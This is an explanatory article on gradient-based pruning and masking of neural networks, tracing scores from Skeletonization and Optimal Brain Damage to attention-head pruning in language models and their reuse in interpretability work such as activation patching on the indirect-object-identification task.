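# Gradient-based pruning and masking of neural networks, and their use to find causally important components

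## What does it mean to remove a unit, and how can a gradient predict the effect?

Pruning means removing parts of a neural network that contribute little to its output. Engineers prune trained networks to make them smaller and faster. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained models arrive at their outputs, use the same calculations to find the parts of a model that cause a particular behaviour. Both groups need to know how the output would change if one part were missing. Removing each part in turn and rerunning the network is accurate, but slow when there are millions of parts. Gradient-based methods estimate the change for every part at once, using a calculation that is already routine in training.

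### Activations, gradients and the graph of a model

A neural network turns an input into an output through many small steps. Each unit multiplies numbers from earlier units by weights, adds them up and passes on a result, called its activation. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations differ from input to input. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. These slopes give the direction for each adjustment. Backpropagation computes all the slopes together. A forward pass runs the network from input to output, then a backward pass works from the output back to the input, applying the chain rule of calculus at each step.

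To compute the derivative with respect to a weight, backpropagation first computes the derivative with respect to the activation that the weight helps to produce. The backward pass therefore also yields the derivative with respect to every activation, and pruning scores and interpretability scores both rely on these derivatives. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calls taking derivatives with respect to activations "a weird thing" to do, since training only uses the derivatives with respect to weights. The quantity being differentiated can be the loss or any other single number computed from the output, and is called the metric, written $M$ below.

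A unit here is any part of a network that one can remove or replace as a whole. It may be a single neuron, a feature map (the grid of activations that one filter in an image network produces) or an attention head. Attention heads are parts of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and move information between positions in the text. Every head adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, therefore write each layer's input as the original word embeddings plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

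That turns the model into a graph. The nodes are the units, and an edge from node $j$ to node $i$ is the term that $j$ contributes to the sum that $i$ takes as input. Replacing a node's output changes its term in the input to every later node, whereas replacing an edge changes that term for only one of them. There are far more edges than nodes, because the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters.

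### What to put in the unit's place

A much-studied test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. A version of the prompt from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right continuation is "Mary". The usual metric is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities, and here

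$$M = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}).$$

This difference equals the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the correct name.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a certain head contributes to that 3.56. The later layers still take the head's output as input, so removing the head means replacing its activation with something else. This is called ablation, and the result depends on what replaces the activation.

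Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. This is the right test for pruning, because a deleted unit contributes nothing, but it is more doubtful for interpretability. Wang and colleagues point out that 0 is an arbitrary value and that later nodes may depend on a unit's average output as a constant offset. Setting the unit to zero then does damage unrelated to the task, and in their experiments it gave noisy results. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the unit's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average kept the information that a head was outputting a name and erased which name it was. But an average can be an activation that no input produces, as Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) note in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

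Counterfactual ablation substitutes the activation that the same unit has on a second, real prompt. The original is called the clean prompt and the second the counterfactual prompt. For the Mary and John sentence a natural partner is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the answer is "John". One word differs. Everything the two prompts share, such as the language, the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, survives the replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend this kind of test for its precision, and warn that it finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Several counterfactuals are possible:

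| Counterfactual prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary gave | John | The name of the indirect object and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | John | The name of the indirect object, which still comes first |
| Mary and John … Bob gave | None | Whether any name occurs twice |

A head that only detects a repeated name has nearly the same activation on the clean prompt as on the first two counterfactuals. Swapping in the activation from either one therefore changes little, and the head can be found only with the third. Vaidvanathan and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 small, where one head in the sixth layer ranked second out of 144 with a third-name counterfactual but dropped out of the top 26 when the counterfactual only exchanged the two names.

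### Activation patching and its cost

This kind of replacement is called activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as using two prompts and three forward passes. For the IOI pair, the first pass runs the clean prompt and records the metric. The second runs the counterfactual prompt and saves the activations. The third runs the clean prompt again, but overwrites one node's activation with the saved one and recomputes all later layers. The node's effect is the metric in the third pass minus the metric in the first. An effect of −1 for a head means that patching it lowered the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by one logit.

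Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patch in the other direction. They run the counterfactual prompt, insert a clean activation, and measure how much of the clean answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are different tests. Inserting a counterfactual activation shows whether the clean one is necessary, while inserting a clean activation shows whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads can do a job alone, overwriting one of them changes nothing, but restoring either brings the behaviour back. If the job needs both heads, overwriting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. The formulas below insert the counterfactual activation into the clean run.

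The measured effect also depends on how the second prompt is made. On factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", Zhang and Nanda compared swapping in another landmark with adding random noise to the landmark's embedding. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, noise produced a peak effect two to five times as high as swapping did. They recommend swapping because noise can put the model into states that ordinary text never produces.

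Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each node and each input, so $n$ units and $p$ inputs take $n \times p$ passes. The same count appears in *Skeletonization* (Mozer and Smolensky, 1988). The 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompt pairs take 144,000 passes, which is manageable for a small model. Finer tests take many more. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, and testing each one at each of 100 word positions takes 120,000 passes for a single prompt pair. Nanda estimates that the gradient method takes the equivalent of about four passes, or 30,000 times fewer. At the level of neurons, each neuron counts as one node per position, so Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion nodes on one prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024).

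Testing every combination of units is infeasible. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) pruned VGG-16, an image network with 4,224 feature maps. Finding the best subset to keep by testing them all would take $2^{4224}$ evaluations.

### The first-order estimate

Take one input and one unit, with activation $a$ in the clean run and replacement value $a'$. Treat the metric as a function of this one activation, with every later layer recomputing as it changes. The exact effect of the replacement is $M(a') - M(a)$. A first-order Taylor expansion, which follows the tangent to a curve instead of the curve itself, gives

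$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a},$$

with the slope taken at the clean value $a$. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the counterfactual, and the slope of the logit difference is 0.5. The estimated effect is $(1 - 3) \times 0.5 = -1$. A head outputs a whole vector of numbers, so one multiplies each number's change by its own slope and adds up the products.

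This method saves computation because the same three passes serve every unit. A forward pass on the clean prompt gives $a$ for every unit, a forward pass on the counterfactual prompt gives every $a'$, and a backward pass from the clean run gives every slope. Each unit then needs only a few multiplications. The backward pass accounts for all routes from a unit to the output, including those through later units, so the method estimates the same total effect that activation patching measures.

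The tangent approximation leaves out a remainder. When the activation is a single number, the remainder equals half the second derivative of $M$, taken somewhere between $a$ and $a'$, times $(a' - a)^2$. It is zero when the metric changes linearly with the activation between $a$ and $a'$, and it can be large when the replacement is far from the original value or the curve bends sharply. Molchanov and colleagues dropped the remainder mainly because calculating it takes a lot of compute.

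### The same estimate from a gate

There is a second way to reach this formula. Put a gate $g$ on the unit, a number that controls how much of the original activation gets through:

$$\tilde{a} = g\,a + (1 - g)\,a'.$$

At $g = 1$ the unit behaves normally, at $g = 0$ the replacement has fully taken over, and in between the later layers receive a blend. By the chain rule, the slope of the metric with respect to the gate is

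$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial g} = (a - a')\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial \tilde{a}}.$$

At $g = 1$ the blend $\tilde{a}$ is just $a$. Closing the gate moves $g$ from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so the first-order estimate of its effect is

$$-\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial g}\right|_{g=1} = (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a},$$

which is the earlier formula again.

Setting $a' = 0$ gives the pruning case. The unit then outputs $g\,a$, and the estimated effect of deleting it is $-a\,\partial M/\partial a$. Molchanov and colleagues derived this product for feature maps from the Taylor expansion. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, derived the same product from gates on attention heads. Both papers use its absolute value as a score. The signed estimate predicts that deletion will hurt performance if it is positive when $M$ is the loss, or negative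 when $M$ is a logit difference in favour of the right answer.

The formula can be used without building the gate. Mozer and Smolensky, who introduced the gate, always left it at 1 and described it as "just a bit of notational convenience". The construction also works for edges, where the blend replaces one term in the input sum of a single later node, and the other nodes downstream still receive the original activation.

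### Why the estimates do not add up

Scores for single units can be exactly right and still give the wrong answer for a group. Take

$$y = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1), \qquad a = 2,\; b = 1,$$

where ReLU, a common step in neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is $y = 2$, and its slope with respect to both $a$ and $b$ is 1. Let $y$ be the metric and 0 the replacement value.

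| Removed | Output afterwards | Exact change | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| $b$ | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0 | −2 | −3 |

Removing $a$ brings the sum inside the ReLU down to 0. Removing $b$ as well takes the sum to −1, but the output stays at 0 because the ReLU is flat below 0. Removing $b$ therefore lowers the output by 1 if $a$ is present and has no effect if $a$ is already gone, so no single score for $b$ can describe both cases. Measuring each unit's individual effect exactly would not help, because those effects also add up to −3.

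Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the same kind of gap in GPT-2 small, using exact patching instead of gradients. Wang and colleagues had proposed 26 of its attention heads as the circuit for IOI, the part of the model that performs the task. Ablating those 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. These effects sum to 6.19, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads therefore raise the logit difference while the circuit is intact, but shift it towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated.

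### Reading the gates or training them

The gate formula allows two different procedures, which Mueller and colleagues class as attribution methods and mask-based methods. Attribution methods leave every gate at 1, compute all the gradients in one backward pass and rank the units by them, so they use information only from the intact network.

The alternative is to train the gates by gradient descent, letting them take values between 0 and 1 while the weights stay frozen. The loss includes a penalty that favours closed gates and a second term that keeps the output close to the full model's. After training, a threshold sets each gate to open or closed, and the complete set of gates is the mask. Bhaskar and colleagues train such a mask over edges. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains one over nodes and compares it with a baseline that ranks nodes by gradient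 scores.

In the ReLU example, training can fully close the gate on $a$. The output is then $\text{ReLU}(g_b - 1)$, where $g_b$ is the gate on $b$. This is 0 for every value of $g_b$ from 0 to 1, so the gate on $b$ can also close without changing the output. A single gradient computed with both gates at 1 still gives $b$ a score of −1. Training a mask can account for such dependence between units, but it needs many forward and backward passes, while the ranking needs one backward pass.

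## How did pruning come to score units by gradients?

In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky introduced the practice of leaving every gate open and ranking units by a gradient. Their networks had only a handful of units. They trimmed these networks partly because smaller networks tend to generalise better to new inputs, and partly to understand what a trained network had learned, by describing it with a few rules instead of many weights. For understanding, they wrote, one may prefer a simple network that is right in 95% of cases to a complex one that is always right.

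### Skeletonization

Mozer and Smolensky argued against judging a unit by the size of its outgoing weights. The effects of large weights can cancel, and the units that receive their input may be saturated, so close to their maximum or minimum that more input hardly changes their output. A unit may also have nearly the same activation on every input, in which case a constant could replace it. They therefore defined the relevance of unit $i$ as how much removing it increases the error $E$, and estimated it by the gate derivative, $\hat\rho_i = -\partial E/\partial g_i$ at $g_i = 1$.

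Their procedure, skeletonization, trains the network until its outputs are close enough to their targets, removes the unit with the smallest $\hat\rho_i$, and repeats. The estimate keeps its sign, so units whose removal should reduce the error are removed first. Because the derivative fluctuated strongly during training, Mozer and Smolensky smoothed it with a running average, 0.8 times the previous average plus 0.2 times the newest derivative.

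They also computed relevance from the absolute difference between output and target, which they called linear error, although training minimised the squared difference. The slope of the squared error shrinks as the output approaches its target. With a target of 1 and an output of 0.99, the squared error has a slope of size 0.02, while the absolute error has a slope of size 1. A unit's estimated relevance under squared error would therefore be close to zero even if that unit were the only reason the output was 0.99 and not −1.

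A small test showed how much the choice of error measure matters. A network with four on/off inputs, A to D, and two hidden units had to switch its output on when A and B were both on (the rule) or when all four inputs were off (the exception). Training produced one hidden unit for the rule, which accounts for 15 of the 16 input patterns, and one for the exception, which accounts for the remaining pattern. Averaged over 100 trained networks, the estimated relevance under linear error was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. Under squared error, the estimates were 0.029 and 0.033, which ranked the units in the wrong order. The networks always learned the exception last, so its single pattern had the largest remaining error and dominated the average.

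Another test had seven input features describing toy trains, which the network had to sort into eastbound and westbound. Six of the features correlated partly with the answer, and the trained network used nearly all of them. But two features are enough if they are "long car" and "triangle load", or "open car" and "white wheels". Randomly removing all but two features would leave one of these pairs 9.5% of the time (2 of 21 possible pairs). Skeletonization found one in all 100 runs. Other trimming procedures that Mozer and Smolensky tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs.

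The estimate ranked units better than it predicted the size of their effects. In a network with four inputs, only the first of which was needed, that input's exact relevance was 5.36 and its estimated relevance was 0.46. Both measures were near zero for the other three inputs, although two of them had sizeable trained weights.

Segee and Carter (1991), in *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, questioned whether the gradient was necessary. They trained networks to compute the sine function, set each weight to zero in turn and recorded the damage. A unit's relevance predicted the damage from deleting its largest weight reasonably well, but the size of the weights predicted relevance about as well and needed no extra backward pass to compute. Mozer and Smolensky had argued that a unit could have large weights and low relevance, but Segee and Carter found that this did not seem to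 occur in practice.

### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

The next methods removed single weights and used second derivatives. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wrote the effect of changing the weights $u_i$ by small amounts $\delta u_i$ as a Taylor series:

$$\delta E = \sum_i \frac{\partial E}{\partial u_i}\,\delta u_i + \frac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \frac12\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j + \dots$$

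The numbers $h_{ij}$ are second derivatives that together form the Hessian matrix. The diagonal entry $h_{ii}$ measures how sharply the error curves as $u_i$ changes, and the off-diagonal entries measure how pairs of weights interact.

Le Cun and colleagues kept only the second of these sums. They dropped the first because they pruned after training had converged. The weights are then at a local minimum of the error, where every slope is zero. They dropped the interactions because the full Hessian of their network, with about 2,600 free parameters, had some 6.5 million entries, and they dropped the higher-order terms by assuming that the error is nearly quadratic. Deleting a weight means $\delta u_k = -u_k$, which gives the weight a saliency of

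$$s_k = \frac{h_{kk}\,u_k^2}{2}.$$

A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 has a saliency of 0.5, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.2 has a saliency of 0.1. Pruning by size would wrongly delete the first weight, which is smaller but has the higher saliency. A backward pass much like ordinary backpropagation computes all the curvatures, which are the diagonal entries of the Hessian, with about as much computation as a gradient requires.

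On a network that read handwritten digits, deleting the weights with the lowest saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights. The sum of the deleted weights' saliencies matched the actual rise in error for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the parameters. After that the two diverged, partly because interactions between weights, which the saliencies ignore, became more important. With retraining, the network could lose about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, with almost no change in performance on training or test data.

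Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected to the diagonal approximation. In every problem they had examined, many entries off the diagonal were as large as those on it. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full matrix $H$. It also asks for the smallest rise in error that is possible if the remaining weights may adjust to the deletion. The answer for weight $w_q$ is

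$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}, \qquad \delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q,$$

where $L_q$ is the rise in error, $\delta w$ is the change to make to all the weights, and $e_q$ selects the column of $H^{-1}$ that belongs to $w_q$. If $H$ is diagonal, $L_q$ reduces to the saliency of Optimal Brain Damage.

Two weights that both equal 1 and have nearly the same effect on the network's output might have a Hessian with diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of 0.9. Optimal Brain Damage predicts that deleting either weight raises the error by 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes one, increases the other to 1.9, and raises the error by only 0.095.

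Hassibi and Stork compared Optimal Brain Surgeon with other pruning methods on a nine-weight network that had learned XOR, a function that is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. They trained the network from several starting points and deleted one weight each time. Only Optimal Brain Surgeon picked a correct weight to delete in every case, and in the example they show in detail, retraining could not repair the other methods' mistakes. On three benchmark problems built from logical rules, Optimal Brain Surgeon reduced networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without loss of accuracy. They suggested that the smallest of these networks were simple enough for someone to read the rules from them.

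Adjusting the other weights is useful for compression, but it means that $L_q$ measures how well the network could perform without a weight after this adjustment. Ablation instead measures what the weight contributes to the network with its other weights unchanged.

### How the first-order term came back

Both second-order methods discard the term on which skeletonization relied entirely, and for the average error their argument is correct. It extends from weights to whole units. Multiplying a unit's output by a gate $g$ has the same effect as multiplying all its outgoing weights $w_k$ by $g$, so

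$$\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial g}\right|_{g=1} = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_k}.$$

At a minimum of the error function, every derivative on the right-hand side is zero, so the signed gate derivative is zero for every unit, however important. Mozer and Smolensky partly avoided this by taking the derivative of a different error function from the one that training had minimised.

The first-order term $y = a\,\partial C/\partial a$, where $C$ is the loss, can average zero across examples and still be large on single ones. If $y$ is 0.3 on half of the examples and −0.3 on the other half, its mean is 0 but the mean of $|y|$ is 0.3. For removal, a zero average gradient does not even guarantee that the mean of $y$ is zero. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) points out that the activation removed with an attention head differs from example to example, so the term is certain to be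 zero only if the gradient is zero on each example.

Molchanov and colleagues based their pruning score on the mean of $|y|$. If $y$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|y| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma.$$

They then mistakenly describe this score as proportional to the variance of $y$, when it is proportional to the standard deviation $\sigma$.

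The variance of the first-order term is closer to what Optimal Brain Damage measures. For a log-likelihood loss, people often approximate the curvature $h_{kk}$ by the average squared gradient, called the empirical Fisher information. The saliency $h_{kk}u_k^2/2$ then becomes half the mean square of the first-order term for that weight, which at a minimum is half its variance. So the absolute first-order score, which uses gradients, is related to the second-order score, which uses curvature.

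Figurnov, Ibraimova and colleagues (2015) had independently arrived at a similar score in *PerforatedCNNs*. They sped up image networks by computing a layer's output at only some positions in the image and copying the rest from the nearest computed position. They chose the positions by their "impact", which is $|a\,\partial C/\partial a|$ summed over the layer's feature maps and averaged over the training set. Skipping positions in one layer changes the impacts in all the others, so they recalculated the impacts as they went. In AlexNet, an early image network, impact was the best way to choose positions for the second layer, but a regular grid did very well for the third.

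Scoring a network before training also avoids the vanishing gradient. In *SNIP*, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) put a gate on every connection of a network with random initial weights, computed the gate derivatives on a single batch of about 100 images, kept the connections whose derivatives had the largest absolute values, and then trained the network. They contrasted this with Mozer and Smolensky's signed score, which is meant to find elements whose removal harms performance least and so assumes a network that already performs well. Before training, a large derivative of either sign indicates a connection through which training can change the loss. For a gate on a single weight, the score equals $|w\,\partial L/\partial w|$, and *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) applied this form to trained image networks.

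### Testing the score on feature maps

Molchanov and colleagues gave the first-order score its most thorough early test. For a feature map with $M$ positions and activations $z_m$, the score on one example is

$$\Theta = \left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_m}\,z_m\right|,$$

which they then averaged over examples. Positions within a map can cancel, because the sum is inside the absolute value, but examples cannot.

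Molchanov and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 to recognise 200 species of birds, then removed each feature map in turn and measured the exact change in the loss. They ranked the maps by these changes, called this ranking the oracle, and used it to decide between signed and absolute changes. The signed ranking first removes the maps whose removal lowers the loss most, while the absolute ranking first removes those whose removal changes the loss least in either direction. Pruning by absolute change kept accuracy higher, even though the signed ranking starts with removals that lower the loss. They attribute this to large individual changes that accumulate and make the network unstable.

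They then used Spearman rank correlation to compare the oracle with scores that take less computation. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the correlations for the bird network and for AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. "Raw" correlations compare the unscaled scores across all layers, and "normalised" correlations compare them after rescaling within each layer.

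| Score | Birds: within layers | Birds: raw | Birds: normalised | ImageNet: within layers | ImageNet: raw | ImageNet: normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.72 | – |
| Mean activation | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Size of weights | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

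The raw first-order score is almost useless for comparing maps in different layers of the bird network. Dividing each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer raises the correlation from 0.14 to 0.73. An accurate estimate of the change in loss would not need this normalisation, because it would already be comparable across layers. Part of the trouble probably comes from the factor $1/M$, which averages over a map's positions, whereas the first-order effect of removing the map is the sum over them. In VGG-16, a map in the first layer has 256 times as many positions as a map in the last. Normalisation removes any factor shared by a whole layer, but it also removes real differences in importance between layers, so it helps only if layers matter about equally.

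The ranking of the methods changes on ImageNet, where Optimal Brain Damage reached 0.72 across layers, the raw size of the weights 0.67, and the normalised first-order score 0.55. Of the five combinations of network and dataset that Molchanov and colleagues tested, this was the only one in which the first-order score did worse than Optimal Brain Damage. The other four were networks they had fine-tuned on small sets of birds or flowers. In their implementation, Optimal Brain Damage's second-order score took 30 times as long to compute as the first-order score, though they note that a better implementation might be only 50% slower.

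They removed one feature map at a time, briefly training the network and recomputing the scores after each removal. On the bird task, the first-order score gave the highest accuracy over nearly the whole range of pruning. Pruning cut a network that recognised hand gestures in video from 37.8 to 3.0 billion operations per input. After further training, its accuracy was 78.2%, down from 80.7% before pruning. Because the networks were retrained, it is hard to credit such results to the score alone. When they pruned AlexNet on ImageNet, the first-order score gave accuracy only 1 to 10 percentage points higher than random removal at equal numbers of feature maps, and 0 to 4 points higher at equal computation.

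### Attention heads

Michel and colleagues applied the score to attention heads in transformers in 2019. Their importance score $I_h$ for head $h$ takes the absolute value of the head's first-order estimate on each input, then averages over inputs. They found the absolute value crucial because, without it, large positive and large negative terms from different examples cancel. They also normalised the scores within each layer, as Molchanov and colleagues had recommended.

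"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" first measured exact effects by removing one attention head at a time from an English-to-French translation model. The encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 96 heads. Removing a head changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of them, and for 4 of those 8 the quality improved. Most heads are therefore redundant as long as all the others remain. In the last layer where the decoder, which writes the French, attends to the encoder's output, keeping only the best head lowered the model's BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, by 13.56 points from 36.05.

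Michel and colleagues then removed heads from the whole model in order of increasing $I_h$, a tenth of them at a time. The translation model lost 20% of its heads without noticeable harm, and BERT, a model that classifies text, lost 40%. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply. Removing heads in order of their exact individual effects worked less well than using the gradient order.

The gradient order worked better than the exact one, but the two differ in more than precision. The exact order used the signed change in BLEU or accuracy, so it first removed the heads whose individual removal improved the score. The gradient order used the estimated absolute change in the loss on each example, averaged over examples. Molchanov and colleagues had already found that absolute changes make a better pruning order than signed ones, even when both are exact. The effect of removing one head also need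 not predict what happens when many are missing. The result is therefore good evidence that $I_h$ gives a useful pruning order, but not that the gradient estimates the effect of one head better than removing that head does.

The gradient score is still a common criterion for pruning heads, and accuracy still often drops sharply as heads are removed. In *Entropy Meets Importance*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) examined this drop in BERT on a task of judging whether film reviews are positive. Some of the heads removed just as accuracy collapsed had low gradient scores even though they attended closely to the words that decide the answer. Some heads with high scores attended mostly to uninformative words. They added a term to the score that favours heads with concentrated attention, which improved the quality of the pruned models by up to 15.2%, but they had to tune the term's weight for each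 task and level of pruning.

*Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) attributes the difficulty to outdated scores. Removing a head changes the activations and gradients of the remaining heads, so the method recomputes every score after each removal.

### Gradient scores in today's language models

The main objection to using gradients to prune large language models is the memory they take. *TriSP* (2026) points out that a first-order score needs the gradient of every weight it covers. Storing these gradients takes about as much memory as storing the weights. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) still describes the compute and memory that gradients require as an unsolved problem. LoRAPrune works around this by computing the score from small adapter matrices added to the model, which made it possible to prune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

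Many pruning methods avoid the backward pass. The best known is Wanda, which scores a weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. *StructPrune* (2025) uses Wanda's score on the grounds that first- and second-order scores often require too much computation or are numerically unstable at scale. Other methods descend from Optimal Brain Surgeon, including SparseGPT, which applies the same mathematics to one layer at a time. These methods are designed to preserve each layer's output, whereas a gradient score is based on the loss of the whole model.

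Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *From Local to Global*, compared the two approaches for removing whole attention heads and MLP channels, the neurons in the layers between attention layers. They scored each head or channel by the average of $|w\,\partial L/\partial w|$ over its weights. Attention heads scored about ten times as high as MLP channels, so they normalised the two groups separately, much as Molchanov and colleagues had normalised layers. Taking the absolute value for each weight prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling within a head, but the score can then only be used to rank heads, not to estimate how the loss would change without one.

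The table gives their results for Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The numbers are perplexities, which measure how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The intact model's perplexity is 12.19. Wanda-sp is a version of Wanda that removes whole heads and channels.

| Share removed | Wanda-sp | Gradient score, one step | Gradient score, 112 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
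| 20% | 22.71 | 17.93 | 17.01 |
| 30% | 35.43 | 26.99 | 24.27 |
| 40% | 51.85 | 53.45 | 34.54 |
| 50% | 81.47 | 159.47 | 64.07 |

Removing the units with the lowest gradient scores in one step works well up to 30% removal but very badly at 50%. Recomputing the scores after each small removal fixes most of this problem without any retraining, probably because a unit that was redundant at the start can become essential once its substitutes are gone. The full run of this iterative method, named GISP, took 112 steps and 126 minutes, while Wanda-sp produced four pruned models in 7 minutes. However, GISP leaves a usable model at every step.

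When there are few units, it is again practical to remove each one and measure the effect directly. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) describes masking each attention head in turn and measuring the rise in loss. The method takes the median over repeated measurements because removing a head occasionally causes a very large loss on a few examples.

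Other recent work combines gradients with Wanda. According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), a variant called Wanda++ computes gradients within one block of layers at a time and improves perplexity by up to 32% over Wanda. *F-WANDA* (2026) uses average squared gradients to decide how much to prune from different parts of a model. With half its weights removed this way, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 41.5% when pruned by Wanda. When the gradients were averaged before squaring, positive and negative values cancelled, which is also why the signed score was uninformative in trained networks. The pruning then became nearly uniform across the model, and the advantage over Wanda disappeared.

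Gradient scores also depend much more on the calibration data, the text used to compute them. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Think Before You Prune* with Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The unpruned model solved 96.74% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. It solved less than 10% after either GISP or Wanda removed 30% of the model using general web text as calibration data. When the calibration data were GSM8K problems with written solutions, it solved 16.38% after pruning with Wanda and 79.68% after pruning with GISP.

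The gradient method rose to 92.65% when it used the model's own solutions and counted the loss only on the words the model generated. Wanda gained almost nothing from using them. At 40% removal, the gradient method fell to 65.13%, because the solutions came from the intact model and no longer resembled what the pruned model would write. Periodically generating new solutions from the partly pruned model raised its score to 81.27%.

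Which units score as unimportant depends on the calibration data and, to a lesser extent, on the loss being differentiated. For multiple-choice questions, *From Local to Global* replaces the ordinary loss with the difference between the loss on the right answer and the average loss on the wrong ones. It does so because pruning can leave the loss on the right answer unchanged and still make the model choose wrongly, by making a wrong answer more probable. On Llama2-13B with half of the heads and channels removed, calibrating on multiple-choice questions instead of web text raised average accuracy from 48.68% to 55.65%, and the new loss raised it further to 57.50%.

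## How was the pruning score reused to find causally important nodes?

Gradient scores depend heavily on the calibration data and the loss, which is a nuisance when compressing a model but useful when looking for the parts that do a particular task. If the data are examples of that task, the parts needed for it should get the highest scores.

Interpretability researchers made three changes to how the pruning score is used. They study the units with the highest scores rather than deleting those with the lowest. They replace an activation with its value on a counterfactual prompt instead of with zero. They differentiate a measure of one behaviour, such as the logit difference between two names, instead of the training loss. In the formula $(a' - a)\,\partial M/\partial a$, the last two changes affect only $a'$, the replacement activation, and $M$, the measure being differentiated.

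### Removing each task's most important heads

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, made only the first of these changes. They trained BERT on five language tasks at once and computed Michel's importance score for each of its 144 heads on each task. Then they removed the 30% of heads that scored highest for one task and tested the model on all five. If the tasks rely on different heads, performance on a task should drop more when its own top heads are removed than when another task's are.

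The table shows the model's performance as a percentage. The last column shows the average result of removing the top heads for each of the other four tasks.

| Task | Intact | Random 30% removed | Own top 30% removed | Another task's top 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 83.91 | 80.68 | 58.23 | 64.30 |
| Spotting duplicate questions (QQP) | 87.64 | 85.42 | 69.43 | 74.04 |
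| Question answering (QNLI) | 90.26 | 85.05 | 57.50 | 66.38 |
| News topics (AG) | 94.50 | 93.65 | 80.01 | 90.48 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 92.05 | 91.23 | 82.45 | 85.47 |

The heads with high scores matter, because removing them does far more damage than removing heads at random. Removing a task's own top heads also hurts performance on that task the most. But for every task except news topics, removing another task's top heads does between two thirds and just over three quarters as much damage. Several tasks therefore share many of the high-scoring heads.

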